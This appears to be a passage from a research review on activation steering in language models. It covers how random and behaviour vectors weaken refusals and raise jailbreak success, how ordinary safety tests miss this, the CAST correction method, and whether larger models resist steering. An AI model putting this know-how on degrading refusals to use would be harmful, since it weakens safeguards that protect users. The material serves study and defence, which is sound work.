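The results for random vectors seem hard to explain by overlap with the refusal direction. A member of the team that tested these vectors gives two reasons why overlap isn't sufficient. First, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions almost never lies close to the refusal direction, yet 387 of 1,000 random directions led to harmful answers on at least five requests. Second, a vector that pushed against refusal should weaken it on most requests, but each of these vectors affected only some.

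A very long vector can push against the refusal direction without lying close to it, so the argument from dimensions is weaker than it looks. The table compares a typical random vector with a hypothetical behaviour vector that overlaps moderately with the refusal direction. Both are at right angles to the original activation.

| | Behaviour vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Relative dose | 0.3 | 2 |
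| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | −0.2 | −0.016 |
| Push against refusal, as a share of the activation's norm | 6% | 3% |
| Original activation's share after normalisation | 96% | 45% |

So even a random vector can push noticeably against refusal at these doses, though about half of them push towards it instead.

The last row suggests another way in which large random vectors could weaken refusals. Adding a perpendicular vector twice as long as the activation makes the sum √5 times as long as the original activation. Normalisation then shrinks the activation's original components to 1/√5, or about 45%, of their usual size, so the next layer receives a weaker refusal signal even if the vector doesn't overlap with the refusal direction. This can't be the full explanation, since normalisation shrinks everything else just as much, and the model still processes the request well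 enough to answer it. Restoring the refusal component to its usual size while keeping the random vector in place would test how much this shrinkage matters.

A stronger argument is that each vector affects only some requests. If overlap with one direction were the only cause, the model should first stop refusing the requests closest to the refusal threshold, whichever vector is added. Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency for this to happen. But they found that combinations of random vectors could have about four times the average effect of single vectors on new requests, so at least some of the harmful vectors seem to share a component that weakens refusals in general.

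The measure that Li and colleagues used also misses harm that positive and negative steering both cause, because it subtracts the attack success rate under negative steering from the rate under positive steering. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that three behaviour vectors raised the success rate of one automated jailbreak attack on Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 29.9 points at a multiplier of 1.5 and 23.6 points at −1.5. The measure gives an effect of only (29.9 − 23.6) / 3 = 2.1 points per unit of the multiplier. Overlap with a single direction can't easily explain why steering either way does harm, because reversing the vector also reverses its push along that direction.

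The two findings are therefore compatible. The doses were probably very different as well. Li and colleagues multiplied raw difference vectors by at most 1.5. If these vectors were about as long relative to the activations as the ones Wu and colleagues measured in Qwen3 models, the largest dose was about 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 2 for the random vectors. Overlap seems to explain most of the differences between behaviour vectors at moderate doses, while the broader disturbance matters more at high doses. Testing both kinds of vector at the same doses in the same model could check this.

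### Steering can pass ordinary safety tests

A steered model may refuse plain harmful requests as reliably as before and still be easier to jailbreak. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied this as a problem of specificity, the requirement that steering change only the intended behaviour. They argue that researchers should check whether a steered model keeps its general abilities and the behaviours closely related to the target, and whether those related behaviours persist under unusual or hostile prompts. Most earlier studies checked only general abilities.

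They tested vectors meant to reduce over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. This is a difficult case because the behaviour being changed is so close to the behaviour that must stay the same. They used five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and built each vector to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The table gives safety scores out of 1 (higher is safer) and the range of changes across the five methods.

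| Model | Plain harmful requests, unsteered | Change | With jailbreaks, unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Steering generally made the models answer more of the harmless requests, as intended. Scores on knowledge and maths tests usually changed little, so testing only general abilities would not have revealed most of the safety loss.

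One of the five methods, partial orthogonalisation, was designed to avoid interfering with refusals of harmful requests. It computes one direction for refusals of harmless requests and another for refusals of harmful ones, then removes any component of the first that lies along the second. In all four models, this kept the safety score on plain harmful requests within 0.05 of the unsteered score, but the score still fell by 0.09 to 0.25 with jailbreaks. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that avoiding one known refusal direction gives only limited protection.

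### Learning which part of the vector to remove

Li and Kasneci tried to find the harmful part of a steering vector directly, without assuming that it lies along a known refusal direction. Their method, CAST, learns a unit vector b, removes the component along it, and restores the vector's original length:

v* = (v − (b·v)b) × ‖v‖ / ‖v − (b·v)b‖

To choose b, CAST compares the steered model with the unsteered one on harmful prompts, including prompts inside jailbreak templates. Its loss is the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, summed over only typical refusal tokens. For a single refusal token, the loss is 0.55 if steering lowers its probability from 0.8 to 0.4, and −0.09 if steering raises it from 0.8 to 0.9. A negative loss means that steering made the model more likely to refuse.

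CAST minimises this loss under two constraints. The corrected vector must keep the model's outputs close to those the original vector produces on prompts that elicit the intended behaviour, and it must not make the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Each constraint has a penalty weight that rises while the constraint is violated and falls once it is met. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for one vector in Llama-3.1-8B, false refusals rose by 50 percentage points and the intended effect disappeared.

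CAST was tested on vectors for accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. The table gives the attack success rate at a multiplier of 1, averaged over plain requests and six jailbreak attacks, three of which CAST hadn't seen in training.

| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
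| Corrected with CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid about 13% of the increase in Qwen2.5-7B, 45% in Qwen2.5-14B and 15% in Llama. CAST undid nearly all of it in Llama and made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering.

The corrected vectors also kept most of the intended effect. The average change in behaviour was 105% of the original vector's in Qwen2.5-7B, 88% in Qwen2.5-14B and 113% in Llama. With the corrected vectors, the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous at most 3.2 percentage points more often than they did without steering.

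CAST also worked for a vector that shortens answers, a purpose with no obvious connection to refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector raised the average attack success rate by 8 points, while the corrected one lowered it by 12.3 points and shortened answers just as much.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety comes from a separable component of the steering vector. Their results show that a vector can have the intended effect without reducing safety, but they don't show that CAST only removes something harmful. Subtracting a component and restoring the vector's length can also add something new. For example, if the steering vector is (1, 0) and CAST removes its component along (0.5, 0.87), the corrected vector is (0.87, −0.5), which has a component along the second axis that the original lacked. CAST can turn a vector to any direction less than 90 degrees away. That may be how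 it made the Qwen models safer than they were without steering, since removing the cause of the harm should only return them to their original level of safety.

Li and Kasneci also compared removing one learned direction with removing subspaces of two, four and eight dimensions. Removing one dimension gave the best balance of safety and intended effect, which they take as support for a low-dimensional harmful component. But this test can't show how many dimensions the component has. Removing a subspace from the steering vector v subtracts Pv, where P is the projection onto that subspace. Pv is a single vector, so removing only its direction from v gives exactly the same result. The differences between the versions must therefore come from how well the optimisation worked.

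The directions learned for different behaviours partly overlapped, with cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. When Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a new sycophancy vector, steering with that vector raised attack success by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. A correction learned for that vector lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered level. A general correction helps, but eliminating the increase seems to require a separate correction for each vector.

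CAST was less reliable at higher steering strengths. At a multiplier of 1.5, the corrected vector for accepting correction still raised Llama's attack success rate by 12.5 points under prefix injection, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector. CAST also didn't fix other side effects of steering. At a multiplier of 1, the three original vectors lowered Llama's score on a maths test by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the corrected ones lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2 points.

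## Are larger models harder to steer?

The evidence doesn't establish that larger models are harder to steer. Two small studies found that steering works less well as models grow, but a better-controlled one found no clear trend between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. One 70-billion-parameter model sometimes restarts an answer that steering has pushed off topic, which smaller models hardly ever do, but it is unclear whether size is the reason.

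### Weaker effects in larger Llama models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered refusal in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built an averaged-difference vector for each layer from multiple-choice questions in which one answer refuses a dangerous request. They gave it the average length of the individual differences, added it at every token position, and tried one layer at a time. The measure was the change in how often the model chose the refusing answer. The effect peaked about 40% of the way through each model, and the peak shrank as the models grew. They summarised this with the curve

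y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions.

The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one. It has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three models, so it could pass through almost any three points that fall and then level off. Its fit to these models is therefore not a good reason to trust its predictions for others.

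Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it, but their own results fit this explanation poorly. After 40% of the depth, about 19 layers remain in the smallest model, 24 in the middle one and 48 in the largest. Yet nearly all of the drop in the vector's effect occurs between the smallest and middle models, which have similar numbers of layers remaining.

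Steering away from refusal also worked much better than steering towards it in all three models. Ali and colleagues think training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, which left little room for more. If larger models start closer to that maximum, they could appear harder to steer even if size itself has no effect. The experiments cover only refusal, so they can't show whether other behaviours follow the same pattern.

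### A narrower range of useful strengths

The 2026 post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports a test, run by the language model Claude, on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. As a steering vector, Claude used the difference between the activations at the last word of "The caracara is an owl" and "The caracara is a hawk". It then asked the steered models what type of bird a caracara is (the correct answer is a falcon) and counted the answers containing "owl". It also scored the models on five simple Python questions at each steering strength. The useful range is the range of strengths at which a model calls the caracara an owl but can still write code.

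This range shrank as the models grew, and the larger ones became incoherent before they answered "owl". A question about geography and another about planets gave the same ordering in the three smallest models. Sharper boundaries between stable regions in larger models might contribute to this narrowing, though the post doesn't test this.

Sweeping the steering strength avoids comparing models at one arbitrary value, but the rest of the design is rough. With five coding questions, a single failure moves the score by 20 percentage points. Each vector came from a single contrast, and the activation at the word "owl" may represent having just read that word more than being about to write it. The author presents the result as a warning sign rather than a proof, and suspects that steering towards a specific false fact is unusually hard.

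### Restarting an answer while steering continues

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied a different kind of resistance. They gave five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic. To steer, they added a dictionary direction from a sparse autoencoder at one layer for every generated token. For each direction, they searched for the strength at which the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

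Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the answers. It counted a new attempt only if the steered model explicitly started again, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". McKenzie and colleagues define endogenous steering resistance as a restart after which the final attempt scores higher than the first.

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a vector that represented body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75, up from 0. The new answer still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

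Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of its 4,877 steered answers and improved 3.8% of the total. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters and at least 4,500 answers each, restarted at most 1.2% and improved under 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B first by a wide margin. Restarting is still a weak defence against steering, since more than 96% of Llama-3.3-70B's steered answers contained no successful restart.

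The rate of successful restarts also depends on steering strength. When McKenzie and colleagues steered along every direction at the same strength relative to the average threshold, the rate peaked at 1.0%, with the strength slightly below that threshold. Weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for it to recover.

### What raises or lowers the restart rate

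To find directions involved in restarting, the researchers compared activations on questions paired with their own answers and on the same questions paired with answers to other questions. This gave 26 dictionary directions. The table shows the effects in Llama-3.3-70B of removing these directions' contributions during steering, removing random directions that were active about as often and as strongly, and adding a prompt instruction to stop and get back on track if the model noticed itself going off topic.

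| Condition | Answers with a restart | Answers with a successful restart |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 directions removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random directions removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Instruction added | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the 26 directions cut restarts by 25% and successful restarts by 27%. With nearly 4,900 answers in each condition, these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. But about three-quarters of the restarts remained, so most of the behaviour doesn't depend on these directions.

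The directions also don't look like a simple detector of off-topic text. Only about half were more active on mismatched answers, yet removing either that half or the rest seemed to reduce restarts in a test on 20 new questions, with about 240 answers per condition. The paper reports that successful restarts fell by 30–45%, but the rates it gives for removing all 26 directions, 5.0% before and 3.8% after, amount to a fall of only 24%. Those rates correspond to about 12 and 9 answers, too few to confirm the effect.

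The instruction made restarts about four times as common, but roughly half of them succeeded with or without it. Fine-tuning had a similar result. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of answers that go off topic and then recover, and calculated the training loss only on the recovery. The more such examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. They used only one training recipe and never steered the model during training, so other training methods might work better.

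### Recovery across tokens

Activation plateaus and self-repair act before the model produces a word, whereas a restart happens only after steering has caused the model to write off-topic text. That text becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the model can respond to it even while the steering vector is still being applied.

A control experiment supports this account. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and let it continue. It restarted 7.0–13.5% of the time, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted 2–3% of the time, and about half of its restarts succeeded. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect a change to its activations. The steered model's lower rates suggest that steering makes recovery harder.

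It is less clear what happens after the restart. Once the model has written a few relevant sentences, they could keep the rest of the answer on topic. A test of this used 447 successful restarts to compare three kinds of steered text. Relevance scores were 8.7 for answers with no help, 30.4 for continuations of an on-topic passage (matched in length to the text after the original restart), and 54.5 for the model's own text after a restart.

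McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. Their comparison probably overstates the other half, because they used only successful restarts. They didn't filter the on-topic passages by outcome, so some of those continuations would have gone wrong anyway. A fairer test would resample the text after each restart.

The design also provides little evidence about whether larger models suppress steering within a single forward pass. The researchers adjusted the steering strength in every model until the first attempts were about equally bad. If the layers of Llama-3.3-70B damped the vector more, the adjustment would have compensated with a longer vector.

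The link between restarts and size is also uncertain. Gemma-2-27B restarted about as rarely as the small models, so the size effect depends on a single large model, which was trained differently from the others. The researchers steered that large model at 41% of its depth, compared with 48–62% in the other models, which left more layers to process the vector. They chose that layer partly because it gave clearer restarts, and acknowledge that this could bias the comparison. The directions came from an autoencoder trained on a later layer, but this mismatch doesn't seem to explain the restarts, because vectors made from Wikipedia article titles at the steered layer gave a similar success rate (3.6% of 278 answers).

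McKenzie and colleagues note that they tested only vectors added at a single layer and didn't steer towards harmful content or dishonesty. Their measure also misses answers in which the model returns to the topic without saying so. They tried using a judge to detect these silent recoveries, but human ratings showed that it greatly overestimated them. Restarts could interfere as much with steering that makes a model safer as with an attack.

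### Differences between model families

Models of similar size often respond very differently to the same method. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It used function vectors and task vectors rather than the averaged-difference vectors used in most steering research. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the antonym of a word. The task-vector method replaces an activation with one from such a prompt. Both methods are meant to let the model do the task without examples in its prompt.

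With default settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that the same model reached with five examples in the prompt in 20% of the combinations of model and task. A search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52%. Task vectors reached the same threshold in 35% of combinations. Much of the apparent resistance to steering with default settings therefore comes from poorly chosen settings, though many combinations failed even after the search.

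Steerability doesn't simply decline with size in these results. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters but less consistently in smaller ones. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear relationship between steering failure and the number of layers or heads, or the width of the residual stream. A third method, DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of late and early layers, clearly improved truthfulness scores in the first Llama model and in Pythia but in almost none of the others.

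Results in *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) suggest even more clearly that settings can distort comparisons between model sizes. The method trains small adjustments to the model's weight matrices, instead of adding a vector, to increase or decrease honesty. Clark scored it on moral dilemmas, giving credit for answers that changed in the intended direction and penalizing other changes. With default settings, the score fell from 38.7 in the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model to 31.2 at 1 billion and 5.5 at 4 billion. After further tuning, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 43.9, the highest of all. Clark attributes the apparent size effect to the amount of tuning each model received. However, the 12-billion figure is the best of several exploratory runs, so it isn't directly comparable with the averages for the smaller models.

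Llama-3.1-8B reached only 9.4 even after tuning, less than half its score with prompting. Clark can't explain this. The continent vectors in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* worked well in the same model, so it doesn't resist steering in general. The problem seems to come from the combination of model and method.

Training after pretraining may also matter. Among OLMo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, the final version trained to follow instructions scored 0.3, and the one trained to reason before answering scored 6.4. But scores typically varied by 5 to 7 points between random seeds, so this gap could be due to chance.

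A vector can have a large effect that isn't specific to its intended task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared function vectors with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.82, and the others had at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, but three control vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. The Qwen model's response wasn't specific to the task, but without these controls the model would have looked moderately steerable.

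### Relative dose and layer

Wu and colleagues tested most directly whether larger models are harder to steer, and their first result was the opposite of the Llama 2 result. When they added raw difference vectors for concepts such as "Paris" at a fixed layer and multiplier, steering appeared to work better in larger Qwen3 models, across sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the relative dose varied unpredictably between the models, and the trend disappeared when they corrected the units, the measure of success, or the choice of layer and strength.

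In their main test, they used relative doses and chose each model's layer and dose using separate concepts. They measured the effect as the increase in the log probability of the target word relative to a control word. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). Over the whole range of sizes, about 4.5 doublings, the interval is consistent with anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3.

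For comparison, the effects in five larger models (24 to 72 billion parameters) ranged from 4.5 to 22.9. The interval therefore makes a steep decline among the Qwen3 models unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a moderate increase. The larger models come from different families and had a coarser search, so their effects don't establish a trend with size, but they show that steering towards simple concepts still works at 70 billion parameters.

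Steering each model at the same fraction of its depth doesn't make models comparable either. The best layer for these concepts was about 80% of the way through every Qwen3 model, while refusal steering in Llama 2 worked best at about 40%.

Comparing raw steering strengths can be misleading in smaller models too. Fan and colleagues found that probe-based vectors needed less than a twentieth of the strength in Llama-3.2-3B that they needed in Qwen3-1.7B or Gemma-2-2B. At one fixed strength, Llama-3.2-3B, the largest of the three, would have seemed by far the easiest to steer.

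### The quality of the vector

A steering vector can fail in a large model because it is a poor estimate of the concept's direction. Braun and colleagues found that vectors work better when the activation differences from their training pairs point in similar directions, and the same pairs may agree less in some models than in others. The caracara test is especially exposed to this problem because its vector comes from one pair. By the earlier formula for sampling noise, such a vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the true average, even if the pairs agree as well as in Braun's most steerable datasets. If pairs agreed less in the larger Gemma models, those models would look more resistant to steering for that reason alone.

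Better representations could also make larger models easier to steer, because a steering vector has little effect when the model barely represents the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average gain in the target word's probability rose from 0.011 to 0.037. The final readout also recovered more of the concepts from earlier layers in the larger models. The steering vectors were used at their raw lengths, so differences in steering strength may explain part of the increase in steerability.

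Vector quality is hard to check. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the positive and negative training activations are well separated. This result held across several model families and after controls for other factors. But *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours such as personality traits and imitations of public figures, found that separation didn't predict success. Matching two models on separation may therefore not ensure that their vectors are equally good.

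### How firmly a model holds a fact

Larger models are usually more accurate on factual questions, which could explain the caracara result even if a vector changes their activations as much as it changes those of smaller models. Suppose two models each assign logits to a correct and a wrong answer, and steering raises the wrong answer's logit by 3 in both.

| | Less certain model | More certain model |
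|---|---|---|
| Lead of the correct answer, in logits | 1 | 6 |
| Probability of the wrong answer, unsteered | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| Probability of the wrong answer, steered | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The effect on the logits is identical, but only the less certain model changes its answer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests a related explanation: larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. If so, a vector at one layer would also change the logits less. Measuring the logits could distinguish the two explanations.

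A well-known fact is harder to override, and for somebody who wants a model to state a falsehood, the reason doesn't matter. But this wouldn't make the model robust to steering in general. Wu and colleagues steered neutral text towards a concept, where there was no fact to overcome, so their result is compatible with larger models resisting false answers. For refusal, larger size might increase the danger, since larger Qwen models were more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction when the prompt contained a jailbreak template.

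### What a fair comparison would need

Several sizes from one family, with the same training data and the same later training, would be the best starting point. Pythia comes close to this but stops at 12 billion parameters. The researchers would then need to:

- build each model's vectors from the same large set of pairs, and check how well the pairs agree;
- apply the vectors at a range of relative doses, and choose the layer and dose for each model on separate examples, with the same amount of searching;
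- compare each vector with random and unrelated vectors of equal length;
- report changes in logits as well as answers, and match the models on how certain they are before steering;
- measure the intended effect at a fixed loss of fluency or ability;
- record both how far the first few tokens change and whether the model recovers later in the answer.

The Qwen3 comparison by Wu and colleagues meets several of these conditions, but it scores single words and doesn't match collateral damage between models. The restart experiments examine whole answers, but include only one model above 27 billion parameters. Combining the two designs within one model family would show whether larger models suppress steering before it affects the text or only recover from it more often afterwards.
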